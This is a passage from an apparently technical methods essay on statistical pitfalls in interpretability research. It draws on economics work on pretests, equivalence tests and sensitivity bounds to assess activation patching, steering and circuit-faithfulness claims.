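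where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The map $W$ doesn't appear in this formula. The researcher can follow it with a random rotation, which ruins the match between the networks, and the score will be exactly the same. In the experiments, the rotation lowered $R^2$, a measure of how well the map predicts the second network's activations, to about −0.96. This is much worse than predicting the average every time.

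The researchers counted a map as acceptable if *either* CKA or $R^2$ was above 0.5, and this rule passed 12 of 20 nulls in the Pythia models. Requiring a high $R^2$ as well would have caught the rotated map, so some of the failures are due to a lenient rule. But the intervention test they added is more relevant. It changes an activation in one network, uses the map to make the corresponding change in the other, and checks whether the outputs change in similar ways. It rejected all 20 nulls and accepted the genuine map in all four cases.

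### The dispute over patching a subspace

Placebos can also help show whether a patch uses the network's normal route or opens a new one. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued that patching a single direction within an activation can create an illusion by opening a dormant route. For example, let $d$ be −1 or +1 depending on which name comes first, and suppose nothing later in the network uses it. Let $s$ be a number that would change the answer if it were nonzero, but is 0 on every prompt.

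Now patch along the direction halfway between the two, which is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The base activation is $(-1,0)$ and the source activation is $(1,0)$. The patch replaces the base's component along this direction with the source's, which gives

$$(-1,0)+\sqrt2\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}=(0,1)$$

The answer changes because $s$ is now 1, but $s$ never differed between the prompts, and the part that did differ has no effect. Replacing the whole activation would give $(1,0)$ and leave the answer unchanged. Patching the whole component as well is therefore a useful check. If patching one direction has a large effect and patching the whole component has almost none, the one-direction patch may have activated a dormant route. This is only a warning sign, because other parts of the activation could cancel a real effect.

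Makelov and colleagues reported such a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues, who included developers of distributed alignment search, argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covered explanations that most researchers would find natural and desirable. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions.

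The objection about the definition has some merit. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on anything later. Almost any direction that tracks a concept across the neurons will lie partly in those dimensions, so this alone doesn't show that a direction is an illusion. In the example, the stronger evidence is that $s$, the part with an effect, never varies in ordinary runs. Researchers can check this by measuring how much the effective part of a direction varies across unpatched prompts.

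### Pushing activations out of their normal range

In the example, the network never produces the patched activation $(0,1)$ by itself. Steering can cause the same problem on a larger scale. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, added multiples of feature directions to the residual stream of Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model. Their largest standard setting added a vector of length 1,000, while the model's own activations had an average length of about 840 during text generation.

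A feature's apparent effect can change with steering strength, so a label based on one setting can miss part of what the feature does. One feature was active when the model gave disclaimers about being an AI. The unmodified model gave these disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. With the feature steered at +1,000, it gave none, which might suggest that the feature suppresses disclaimers. At +500, the model replaced the disclaimer with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent.

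To separate the effect of a direction from the effect of a large disturbance, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used random directions that changed the activations' length by the same amount and rotated them by the same angle. Suppressing three related features together made the model fill recipes and car-repair instructions with placeholder words in 7 of 72 answers. Fifty random directions did this in 6 of 2,400. The size of the disturbance therefore doesn't explain this kind of damage. However, their intervals are probably too narrow, because the answers came from a few prompts used repeatedly.

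However, the random directions reduced the variety of words in the answers by about a third. A researcher who compared the feature directions only with the unmodified model would wrongly attribute all such damage to the features. In some conditions, the answers also passed the usual checks for broken text even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal.

Even when the changes are the same size, a learned feature is more likely than a uniformly random direction to lie along directions in which activations often vary. One remedy is to draw random directions with the same covariance as the activations, as Korznikov and colleagues did for some of their initial dictionaries. Smaller changes also help because they keep the activations closer to values that the model produces by itself.

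### Why placebos say little about additivity

A patching experiment doesn't need a placebo test for the interaction, because a fourth forward pass measures it. A placebo would also be a poor substitute for that measurement, since it is informative only if a violation in the real analysis would also appear in the placebo analysis, and interactions don't carry over. For example, the backup heads in GPT-2 small are a product of training. There is no reason to expect them in a version with random weights, so its heads could have nearly additive effects even though the trained model's heads do not.

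Random heads in the trained model have the same limitation. The random sets that Gong and colleagues ablated were roughly additive, but the Name Movers and their backups were not. Testing only the random sets would therefore have suggested that additivity was safe to assume.

The indirect-object circuit passes a demanding placebo test but fails additivity. It is more faithful than random circuits that contain 90% of the model's connections, which is good evidence that Wang and colleagues found something specific to the task. But the effects of noising its heads separately add up to about a fifth more than the effect of noising them together.

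## When passing a test means little

Economists usually pretest for parallel trends before they estimate an effect. They run a placebo test that compares how the two groups' outcomes changed in the years before the treatment, and they go ahead if the difference is not statistically significant. Roth (2022), in *Pre-test with Caution*, points out that this test often misses violations large enough to matter, and that the samples that pass it can give worse estimates than samples in general.

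### Violations that the test misses

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a violation of a given size. For a normally distributed estimate and a two-sided test at the 5% level, power depends only on the size of the violation relative to the standard error:

| True violation, in standard errors | Chance of detecting it |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% (false alarms) |
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 52% |
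| 3 | 85% |
| 4 | 98% |

Suppose that a treatment has no effect, but the gap between the treated and untreated groups grows by the same amount every period. The researcher makes one comparison before the treatment and one after it, with equal precision. The trend then produces a pretrend and a false effect of the same size. If the pretest detects the trend only half the time, the researcher will also find a significant effect half the time, which is ten times the nominal error rate of a 5% test. Adding earlier periods makes the trend easier to detect, but the bias grows with each period after the treatment.

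Roth and colleagues, citing Bilinski and Hatfield, explain that a significance test limits false alarms to 5% but does not limit misses, which are the more serious error in a pretest. They also repeat Kahn-Lang and Lang's warning that even a very precise pretest covers only the period it examines. The average heights of boys and girls rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge, but the earlier parallel growth does not justify attributing the later difference to bar mitzvahs.

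### How passing changes the estimate

Roth (2018), in *Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?*, traces the second fault to noise that the pretest and the estimate share, because both use the last period before the treatment as their baseline. Suppose that the true gaps between the groups in three successive periods are −1, 0 and 1, and that the treatment, which begins in the third, has no effect. Without noise, the pretest would give a difference of −1 and the main analysis would give a false effect of 1. If noise lowers the middle gap to −0.6, the measured pretrend shrinks to −0.4, so the sample is more likely to pass, but the false effect grows to 1.6.

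Let $\hat\tau$ be the estimated effect and $\hat p$ the estimated pretrend, with true value $p$. If the two estimates are jointly normal, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\tau\mid\text{pass}]=\tau+\delta+\frac{\text{Cov}(\hat\tau,\hat p)}{\text{Var}(\hat p)}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat p\mid\text{pass}]-p\big)$$

where $\tau$ is the true effect and $\delta$ is the bias from the violation itself. To derive this, subtract from $\hat\tau$ the part that $\hat p$ predicts. The remainder is independent of $\hat p$, so passing the test can't change its average. Only the predicted part moves, and the last term is the amount by which it moves.

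A violation of two standard errors means $p=-2$ and $\delta=2$. If the noise is independent and equally large in every period, the correlation between the estimates is one half. Samples that pass the test have an average pretrend of −1.18 instead of −2, so the last term is half of 0.82, or 0.41. This raises the bias from 2 to 2.41, an increase of about a fifth.

Roth proves that passing worsens the bias if the violation always runs in one direction and the estimates have equal variances and equal positive correlations, but in other cases it may not. If parallel trends holds, an ordinary two-sided pretest discards samples evenly on both sides, so the estimate stays unbiased. If the two estimates are uncorrelated, the last term is zero and only $\delta$ remains. Passing can even reduce the bias, as it can in studies of job training. People often enter training after a temporary fall in earnings,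 so their earnings are higher both before and after that low point. Selecting samples with a small pretrend then pulls the estimated effect down, towards the truth.

A pretest may also reduce the average bias across a literature while increasing it among the flawed studies that are published. Suppose half of all studies have the two-standard-error violation above and the rest have none. The flawed studies pass 48% of the time and the sound ones 95% of the time, so only a third of the studies that pass are flawed. Those flawed studies are on average a fifth more biased than flawed studies as a whole, but publishing only the studies that pass still lowers the literature's average bias by about 19%. If 95% of all studies are flawed, about 91% of those that pass are flawed. That small reduction doesn't offset the extra bias in the flawed studies, so the average bias rises by 15%.

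### Twelve published studies

To find out how much this matters in practice, Roth searched three leading economics journals from 2014 to mid-2018 and found 70 papers with a plot of trends around a treatment. Most lacked usable data, and after other exclusions 12 remained. None of the 12 discussed how large a pretrend its data could rule out. For each, Roth used the published standard errors and correlations to calculate what would happen under a steady trend that the pretest detects 50% or 80% of the time. The ranges below cover the 12 studies.

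| | Trend detected 50% of the time | Trend detected 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% intervals that miss the true average effect | 9% to 76% | 14% to 98% |
| The same, among samples that pass | 9% to 87% | 25% to 100% |
| Change in bias from passing, average effect | −25% to +48% | −29% to +64% |
| Change in bias from passing, first period's effect | −29% to +103% | −34% to +120% |

The main problem is the pretest's low power. Even trends that it would detect 80% of the time often produced a bias about as large as the published effect. Conditioning on passing the pretest increased the bias in the average effect in 10 of the 12 studies, but with the harder-to-detect trend the median increase was only about 12%. The median increase was about 51% for the effect in the first period after treatment, when the trend has had less time to accumulate.

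Twelve papers are a small sample, and Roth notes that journals may favour papers whose pretests found nothing, which would select for tests with low power. The calculations also assume a steady trend. A trend that steepens over time would be harder to detect and would bias the estimates more.

A pretest with these faults can still be better than none. In *Beyond the Illusion of Power*, Ghose Chowdhury (2026) simulated studies in which the treatment had no effect but the groups' trends differed. Without a pretest, 72% of the studies reported a significant effect. Among studies that passed a pretest, 25% did, which is still five times the nominal 5% error rate. Ghose Chowdhury attributes the remaining errors to selection, but the fall from 72% to 25% suggests that the pretest did more good than harm here.

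### Showing that a violation is small

Roth's first remedy is a power calculation. The researcher specifies a violation that would overturn the conclusion and works out how often the pretest would detect it. If the pretest would detect it only 20% of the time, passing provides almost no reassurance. Readers can use this calculation to judge how much weight to give a pass, though it doesn't remove the selection effect.

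An equivalence test goes further by reversing the burden of proof. The ordinary pretest assumes that there is no violation unless the data show one. Dette and Schumann (2023), in *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation*, start from the hypothesis that the violation is at least as large as some limit $U$:

$$H_0:\ |p|\ge U\qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\ |p|<U$$

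The researcher has to reject $H_0$ before calling the violation small. At the 5% level and with a reasonably precise estimate, this requires roughly that $|\hat p|+1.645\,\text{SE}$ be less than $U$. Consider two studies with the same estimated violation and a limit of 0.2:

| Estimated violation | Standard error | Ordinary pretest | Equivalence test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | Passes | Fails |
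| 0.10 | 0.01 | Fails | Passes |

An imprecise study is more likely than a precise one to pass the ordinary pretest. The equivalence test reverses this, so collecting more data makes it easier to pass when the violation is small.

Researchers have to justify their choice of $U$ with an argument from the subject matter. When no limit is obvious, Dette and Schumann recommend reporting the smallest limit at which the data would pass the test, which is about 0.26 for the first study above and 0.12 for the second. Readers can then compare that number with the estimated effect.

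They applied this to a well-known study of police and crime. After a terrorist attack on a Jewish institution in Buenos Aires in 1994, the police guarded certain city blocks, and Di Tella and Schargrodsky compared car thefts on 37 protected blocks with thefts on the rest of the 876 in their data. They estimated that protection reduced thefts by 0.058 to 0.081 per block per month, and their ordinary pretest found no violation of parallel trends. Dette and Schumann calculated the smallest limits that the same data would pass, using one, two or three months from before the attack:

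| Measure of the pretrend | June | May and June | April to June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest monthly difference (three versions of the test) | 0.147–0.156 | 0.141–0.156 | 0.137–0.150 |
| Root mean square of the differences | 0.152 | 0.120 | 0.129 |
| Average difference | 0.147 | 0.086 | 0.093 |

Every limit exceeds the largest estimated effect. The average gives the most favourable figures, but averaging can cancel positive and negative differences, similar to how interactions can cancel in a circuit's total.

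The limits show that the data can't rule out a pretrend as large as the effect, but not that there was one. With only 37 protected blocks, differences between single months are noisy, and the estimated effect pools several months. Dette and Schumann therefore go a little too far in concluding that it is questionable whether the police had any effect. Donohue and colleagues provide better evidence against the original study. They found that parallel trends looked implausible in more detailed data and that the protection may have affected neighbouring blocks.

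Roth and colleagues point out that passing an equivalence test doesn't make the confidence interval for the treatment effect valid, that selection can still distort the estimate, and that it is unclear what to do after failing one. For these reasons, economists increasingly use bounds instead of a pass-or-fail decision.

### Buying power with prompts

Researchers can easily add prompts to make a test more sensitive, whereas a researcher who studies American states can't add more states. Suppose a violation is as large as one standard error, which gives the test a 17% chance of detecting it. Four times as many prompts halve the standard error of an average, so the same violation equals two standard errors and the chance of detecting it rises to 52%. With sixteen times as many prompts, the chance is 98%.

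For 80% power, the required number of prompts is about

$$n\approx 7.8\,\Big(\frac{s}{v}\Big)^2$$

where $v$ is the smallest violation that would matter and $s$ is the standard deviation across prompts. Suppose that a head's interaction with the rest of the network varies between prompt pairs with a standard deviation of 1 logit, and that an average interaction of 0.1 would change the conclusion. The researcher needs about 780 pairs, or some 3,100 forward passes. Halving $v$ to 0.05 quadruples both figures.

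Only independent prompts count in the formula. A thousand sentences that put new names into the same template provide a lot of evidence about names but none about other templates. Adding prompts also doesn't help when the claim is about how networks develop in general, because each new observation then requires training another network.

With enough prompts, failing a test can also mean little, because the test can detect violations too small to matter. Roth and colleagues expect that economists with enough precision would nearly always reject exactly parallel trends, and the same is true of exact additivity. An average interaction of 0.01 logits changes the odds of "Mary" by 1%. If the interaction's standard deviation across prompt pairs is 1 logit, a test on 1,000 pairs would reject additivity about 6% of the time, barely above the 5% false alarm rate. A test on a million pairs would reject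 it every time. The interaction is equally unimportant in both cases, so the researcher should report its size with an interval and compare it with a limit chosen in advance. For a claim about a fixed list of prompts, the researcher can compute the interaction directly, so there is no sampling error and no need for a test.

A test can be called an equivalence test without requiring evidence of equivalence. Shi and colleagues' "equivalence" test for circuits checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a prompt. If equal chances are the null hypothesis, a circuit can pass because the researcher used too few prompts. Equal chances are also a weak form of agreement. A circuit whose logit difference is 3 higher than the full model's on half the prompts and 3 lower on the other half would pass with any number of prompts.

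### Keeping what passes

Interpretability researchers select their results far more than economists do, because they try many heads, layers, prompts and circuits and write about the ones that pass. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any effect on a task, tests at the 5% level would still flag about seven of them. A design whose identifying assumption is violated by two standard errors passes 48% of the time, so a researcher who tries three such designs independently has an 86% chance of finding at least one that passes. Roth warned economists in 2018 about searching through bad designs in this way.

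Choosing the highest-scoring circuit also inflates its score. Suppose 20 candidate circuits all have a true faithfulness of 80%, and the researcher measures each with an independent error of 3 percentage points. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 86% on average, but if the researcher measures that circuit again on new prompts, its expected score is 80%.

For this reason, the researcher should choose the circuit on one set of prompts and estimate its faithfulness on another. If the two sets are drawn independently, the covariance in Roth's formula is zero, and so is the selection term. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) gets a similar result in economics without splitting the data. Its pretest uses only untreated observations, and passing it doesn't distort the later estimate if the errors are independent and have equal variance.

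Neither approach removes $\delta$, the bias from the violation itself, and some ways of removing the covariance increase the total bias. Roth (2018) considers an adjusted estimate that subtracts the part of $\hat\tau$ that the pretrend predicts. This estimate is more precise than the ordinary one if parallel trends holds. But in the earlier example with a violation of two standard errors, its bias is 3, compared with 2.41 for the ordinary estimate among samples that pass.

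Testing on separate prompts can't reveal a bias that all the prompts share. If the honest texts in a dataset are also the formal ones, a feature that responds to formality will pass as an honesty feature in both halves of the dataset, and a larger random sample of the same kind may not expose the mistake.

Ghose Chowdhury's simulations include a numerical example of this from economics. To estimate the effect of schooling on earnings, economists have used an instrument, a variable such as living near a college that changes how much schooling people get and is supposed to affect their earnings in no other way. If the instrument shifts schooling by $\pi$ but also shifts earnings directly by $\gamma$, the estimate is off by $\gamma/\pi$ in a large sample, and adding more data does not reduce the error. In the simulations, the bias grew from 0.05 with 100 observations to 0.40 with 10,000, but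 only because the design made the instrument weaker as the sample grew. With an instrument of fixed strength, the bias would stay the same while the confidence interval narrowed around the wrong value.

### Testing while still looking

Held-out prompts are fully separate only the first time someone uses them. In practice, researchers look at a result after a few hundred prompts, decide whether to run more, and look for failures. An ordinary confidence interval assumes they fixed the number of prompts in advance. A researcher who tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 19% chance of a false alarm.

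Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (July 2026) addresses this with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives an interval $C_n$ after every observation $n$, such that

$$P(\theta\in C_n\ \text{for every}\ n)\ge 1-\delta$$

where $\theta$ is the average score that the claim is about and $\delta$ is now the permitted error rate, such as 0.05. Because all the intervals hold at once, the researcher can look as often as they like and stop for any reason.

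The simpler of Asiaee's two constructions divides the permitted error $\delta$ among all possible sample sizes, allotting $\delta_n=6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$ to the interval at size $n$. These amounts sum to $\delta$. For scores between 0 and 1, the interval extends $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta_n)/(2n)}$ on either side of the average. After 2,000 observations this is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for an interval whose sample size the researcher fixed beforehand. The extra width allows the researcher to check the results as the data accumulate.

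The second construction is much tighter when scores vary little. For each candidate value $m$ of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with \$1 and bets on whether the next score $Y_t$ will be above or below $m$. After $n$ scores the gambler has

$$K_n(m)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_t(Y_t-m)\big)$$

where the bet $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier scores. If $m$ is the true average, no betting strategy has an expected profit, and the chance of ever reaching \$20 is at most 5%. The 95% interval therefore excludes every $m$ against which the gambler has at least \$20.

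Asiaee tested both constructions on circuits for the indirect-object task, scoring each circuit by the fraction of the gap between corrupted and clean output that it recovers. A circuit is certified at a target score once the lower end of its interval reaches that target. As in an equivalence test, the burden of proof is on the researcher, because a circuit can't be certified with too little data.

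| Circuit | Average recovery | Pairs needed for 0.90, simple construction | Pairs needed for 0.90, betting | Pairs needed for 0.95, betting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 heads | 0.964 | More than 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 heads | 0.959 | More than 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

The 7-head circuit needs the most pairs for the higher target because its average is so close to 0.95. After 2,000 pairs, the betting intervals extend about 0.005 on either side, so the intervals for the 3-head and 7-head circuits overlap. To rank two explanations, Asiaee recommends testing both on the same prompts and interventions and building an interval for the difference. In the digit-recognition experiment, a network with units merged in one way agreed with the original about 3 percentage points more often than a network with units deleted at random. The betting interval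 for that difference excluded zero, but the simple interval did not.

The method also lets researchers concentrate on likely failures without changing the claim being tested. They draw some interventions from the distribution that the claim is about and the rest from wherever failures seem likely, then weight the scores to correct for the uneven sampling. This keeps the estimate unbiased, but it didn't reduce the number of observations needed in Asiaee's tests. To show that a poor explanation fell below a fidelity of 0.70, sampling guided by earlier failures took a median of 118 observations, while ordinary random sampling took 88. To certify a good explanation at 0.90, guided sampling took 3,800 and random sampling took 1,217. Each median comes from only five runs, so the first difference may be due to chance.

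Asiaee tested the guarantee with 500 runs per setting, including one protocol that checked the interval after every ten observations and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The simple intervals contained the true value in every run. The betting intervals contained it in 93% to 100% of runs, at or above the guaranteed rate in every setting.

The guarantee covers one claim that the researcher has fixed in advance. It still holds if the researcher collects more data for that claim, but changing the circuit creates a new claim that it doesn't cover. If the researcher lists the candidates beforehand, dividing $\delta$ by their number keeps the intervals valid even when the researcher picks the best one. For 144 heads, this modestly widens the simple interval at 2,000 observations, from 0.070 to 0.078 on either side. A researcher who keeps devising new circuits after seeing the results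 can't list them beforehand, so each new attempt needs fresh prompts or a reserved part of $\delta$.

Asiaee states explicitly that the method solves an estimation problem, not an identification problem. It can give a narrow interval for a score that doesn't measure what the researcher cares about. Requiring scores to lie between 0 and 1 can also hide important effects. Munigety's recovery scores of 1.02 for head 9.9 and −0.54 for head 10.7 would enter the average as 1 and 0, so the certified figure would not show that head 10.7 pushes towards the wrong name.

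## Bounding a conclusion when an assumption fails

An equivalence test still ends in a pass or a fail, but a conclusion may hold under a small violation of an assumption and fail under a large one. Researchers can use a bounded-violation analysis to find how large the violation would have to be before their conclusion no longer followed. Duarte (2026), in *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions*, calls it a false dichotomy to treat an assumption as either defensible or not.

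### Treating the violation as an unknown

Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, developed this kind of analysis for difference-in-differences. For each period $t$, let $\delta_t$ be the treated group's change without the treatment minus the comparison group's change. Parallel trends says that $\delta_t=0$ after the treatment begins. If it isn't zero, then with a single period after the treatment

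$$\text{difference-in-differences}=\tau+\delta_{\text{after}}$$

where $\tau$ is the true effect. Nobody can observe $\delta_{\text{after}}$, but the same quantity is observable in every earlier period, when neither group had been treated. Rambachan and Roth use the earlier values to limit the unobserved one.

Their relative-magnitudes rule, which builds on work by Manski and Pepper on American gun laws, is

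$$|\delta_{\text{after}}|\le \bar M\cdot\max_{v\ \text{before}}|\delta_v|$$

The rule allows a violation up to $\bar M$ times as large as the worst one seen before the treatment. This makes sense if violations come from economic shocks that are about as large after the treatment as before it. Rambachan and Roth suggest $\bar M=1$ as a natural benchmark when the periods before and after the treatment are similar in length.

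Their smoothness rule is for slow-moving differences, such as long-run changes in labour supply:

$$|\delta_t-\delta_{t-1}|\le M$$

With $M=0$, the gap between the groups must keep growing or shrinking at its earlier rate. A larger $M$ lets that rate change by up to $M$ each period.

Both intervals are easy to compute for the earlier example, in which the treated group's risk fell from 0.35 to 0.30 and the untreated group's rose from 0.05 to 0.10, giving a difference-in-differences of −0.10. Suppose the risks one period earlier were 0.30 for the treated group and 0.04 for the untreated group. Before the treatment, the treated group's risk rose by 0.05 and the untreated group's by 0.01, so the earlier violation is 0.04.

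| $\bar M$ | Allowed violation | Interval for the effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 1 | −0.04 to 0.04 | −0.14 to −0.06 |
| 2 | −0.08 to 0.08 | −0.18 to −0.02 |
| 2.5 | −0.10 to 0.10 | −0.20 to 0 |
| 3 | −0.12 to 0.12 | −0.22 to 0.02 |

The conclusion that the treatment lowered the risk has a breakdown value of 2.5. Under the smoothness rule, the center of the interval moves to −0.14, which would be the effect if the treated group's risk had gone on rising by 0.04 more than the untreated group's. The interval therefore runs from $-0.14-M$ to $-0.14+M$, and the breakdown value is 0.14. The two breakdown values are in different units, but in both cases the conclusion fails when $\delta_{\text{after}}=-0.10$, which means that the treated group's risk would have fallen to 0.30 without the treatment.

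When a simple curve fits the earlier trend well, *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) uses the extrapolated value, here −0.14, as a point estimate and the bounds as a complement. The bounds are still useful because a good fit before the treatment doesn't show that the curve would have continued afterwards.

Knowledge of the setting can tighten the interval. If another policy that raises the risk began at the same time, the violation can't be negative, so the effect is at most −0.10 whatever the value of $\bar M$. The bounds are wider for later effects because violations accumulate. In the fifth period after treatment, the relative-magnitudes rule allows a violation five times as large as in the first. The smoothness rule allows the trend to depart from the straight line by $M+2M+3M+4M+5M = 15M$, compared with $M$ in the first period.

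These calculations treat the averages as exact. With real data the earlier violations are estimates, and Rambachan and Roth's confidence intervals allow for that noise as well as for the unknown violation. Noisier estimates therefore widen the interval, whereas they make an ordinary pretest easier to pass. Under the smoothness rule, the interval for the first period is always $2M$ wide without noise, and a fixed-length confidence interval works well. Under relative magnitudes, the width depends on the true size of the earlier violations, which has no upper limit, so the only valid fixed-length interval is the whole number line. Rambachan and Roth recommend a method for that rule whose interval width adapts to the data.

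### A published breakdown value

Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, studied how the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results affect Reddit, a large discussion site. The summaries can draw on ordinary Reddit communities but not on those marked unsafe for work, so the study used the excluded communities as the comparison group. The data covered 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025, with treatment starting on August 15, 2024. Compared with the excluded communities, the ordinary ones gained 12.0% in daily comments and 12.4% in daily commenters.

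The breakdown value, which Zhang and colleagues define as the largest $\bar M$ at which the interval still excludes zero, was 0.30 for one of these results and 0.50 for the other. A violation about a third to half as large as the worst one before August 2024 could therefore make the data compatible with an effect of zero. Both values are well below the benchmark of 1, whereas the Medicaid study's result held at an $\bar M$ of 5. The sign of the effect is therefore not settled for readers who expect later violations to be about as large as earlier ones, although this doesn't mean that the true effect is zero.

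Breakdown values from different studies aren't directly comparable, because each is a multiple of that study's own worst earlier violation. A study with one unusual month before the treatment will have a low breakdown value even if the other months were calm. In the Reddit study, Google released the summaries to all American users in May 2024, three months before the treatment date. If the summaries changed activity on Reddit during those months, the analysis would count part of the treatment's effect as an earlier violation.

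An early effect of this kind violates the assumption that the treatment does nothing before it begins. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) relaxes this assumption and parallel trends together. The breakdown value then becomes a breakdown frontier, a curve of combinations at which the conclusion just fails. In the example above, suppose the treatment had already raised the treated group's risk by $a$ in the period before its official start. The effect is then $-0.10+a-\delta_{\text{after}}$. The conclusion fails if $a$ is 0 and parallel trends is off by 0.10 in the unfavourable direction. It also fails if $a$ is 0.04 and parallel trends is off by only 0.06, a case that separate breakdown values for the two assumptions would miss.

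### When calm trends mislead

Two papers from 2026 object to using earlier trends to bound later violations. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (Arora and Chand, 2026) considers treatments that reach different groups at different times. Suppose two groups are equally large and the treatment does nothing. Before treatment, one group rises by 4 points relative to the comparison group and the other falls by 4. Afterwards, the first keeps rising by 4 and the second levels off. The pooled earlier violation is 0 and the pooled "effect" is +2. Because $\bar M$ times zero is zero, the relative-magnitudes interval contains only +2 however large $\bar M$ is, so the false effect has no breakdown value.

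In a real example from the American shale boom, a relative-magnitudes analysis supported a rise in house prices of 6.7 log points, about 7%, in counties where oil and gas production took off. The effect was essentially zero in the counties where production did not begin during the housing run-up of the mid-2000s.

To fix this, Arora and Chand drop groups whose earlier trends were not close to flat and estimate the effect for the rest. This selection brings back the pretest bias that bounds were meant to avoid, so they correct the interval for the selection and then widen it for violations that the selection may have missed. The estimate covers only the remaining groups, and the effect there may differ from the effect in the dropped ones. They therefore report intervals for both populations and how different the effects in the dropped groups would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

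Leavitt (2026), in *Beyond Pretrends*, points out that earlier trends can be parallel while other evidence contradicts the result. Suppose both groups rose by 1 point in every earlier period, and after the treatment the comparison group rises by 5 while the treated group again rises by 1. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of −4, and because there was no earlier violation of parallel trends, the relative-magnitudes interval again contains only that value. But a researcher who predicted the treated group's path from its own past would find no effect, because the group kept rising by 1 point per period.

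Leavitt proposes limiting the violation by the largest difference between the comparison group's latest change and the alternative predictions, such as the treated group's earlier changes. In the example this difference is 5 − 1 = 4, so at $M=1$ the interval runs from −8 to 0. If all the predictions match, the earlier trends must have been parallel, but the predictions can differ even when the earlier trends were parallel. The two kinds of bound gave different results in Leavitt's study of how a labour supply shock in South Africa affected votes for apartheid-era policies.

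This repair can be too cautious. If a recession hits both groups equally, the comparison group departs from its own past and the interval widens, even though difference-in-differences is designed to remove such shared shocks. The bound is most useful when there is reason to think something affected only the comparison group.

### What could stand in for earlier periods

To use relative magnitudes on a network, a researcher needs measured violations and a reason to expect the unmeasured ones to be of similar size. Economists justify this expectation by pointing out that the earlier periods involve the same groups facing the same kinds of shocks. Development Impact, a World Bank blog, adds that a long earlier record is reassuring because a difference in trends has had many chances to appear.

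Other components are a poor substitute for earlier periods, because a head's interaction depends on what the head does in the network, and no common process keeps the interactions similar in size. Measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues show how such an analysis could go wrong. Suppose a researcher has patched heads 10.10 and 10.7 of GPT-2 small in both directions and found interactions of −0.368 and 0.365. The researcher has only the denoising effect for head 9.6, 1.085, and concludes that corrupting the head in a clean run would lower the logit difference. The breakdown value is 1.085/0.368, or 2.9, which looks reassuring. But the actual interaction is −1.558, more than four times the largest one measured, and corrupting the head raises the logit difference by 0.473. If the researcher had also measured head 8.6, whose interaction is 1.236, the breakdown value would have been only 0.9.

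Using measured pairs to bound larger sets works even less well. In the earlier example of three heads that can each do a job alone, every pairwise interaction is zero, so the bound on the three-way interaction is zero at any $\bar M$, as it was with the flat pooled trend in the shale study. The actual three-way interaction is not zero. Bounding every group separately makes the total bound too loose. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit form 67,108,512 groups of three or more. Even if each group's interaction were at most a millionth of a logit, the total could reach 67 logits, while the model's preference for "Mary" averages less than 4.

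Families of prompts are more promising. Suppose a researcher measures the size of an interaction in $k$ sentence templates and wants to bound it in a new one. If all $k+1$ templates are random draws from the same collection, each is equally likely to have the largest interaction. The chance that the new one exceeds all the others is then at most

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

With 19 tested templates, the rule with $\bar M=1$ therefore holds with at least 95% probability. Economists can't usually make this argument, because governments don't pick the start date of a policy at random. Interpretability researchers can extend the result to ordinary text only if they sample the templates from ordinary text instead of writing them all themselves. They should also record the interaction in each template before averaging, since interactions with opposite signs could cancel, as the trends did in the shale study.

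Duarte's method limits the share of the population for which an assumption may fail, so it doesn't require a guess about how large a violation could be. The robustness value is the smallest share at which the sign of the effect is no longer certain. Duarte developed the method for variables with a limited number of values, but the idea also works for any score with a fixed range. Asiaee's three-head circuit recovered 96.4% of the gap between corrupted and clean output, with scores limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose that a share $\theta$ of future prompts is of an untested kind, on which the circuit could score anything in that range. The average is then at least $(1-\theta)\times0.964$, which stays above 0.90 as long as $\theta$ is below 6.6%. If a tenth of the prompts are of an untested kind, the bound no longer guarantees an average of 0.90.

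### When the curvature bound is useful

The curvature bound on an interaction needs no comparison with other components. It multiplies the sizes of two changes, one in the component and one in the rest of the stream, by the largest curvature of the later layers between them. Its weakness shows up even in the earlier example of an attention head that gives a position the weight $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Let the score $s$ start at −5 and let two components each add the same amount to it:

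| Added by each component | Weight with neither, one and both | Actual interaction | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.007, 0.011, 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.007, 0.500, 0.993 | 0 | 2.4 |

The bound is close to the truth for the small change but useless for the large one, because the interaction can't be larger than 1 anyway when both components only increase a weight between 0 and 1. The bound uses the largest curvature anywhere in the range and ignores that positive and negative curvature can cancel.

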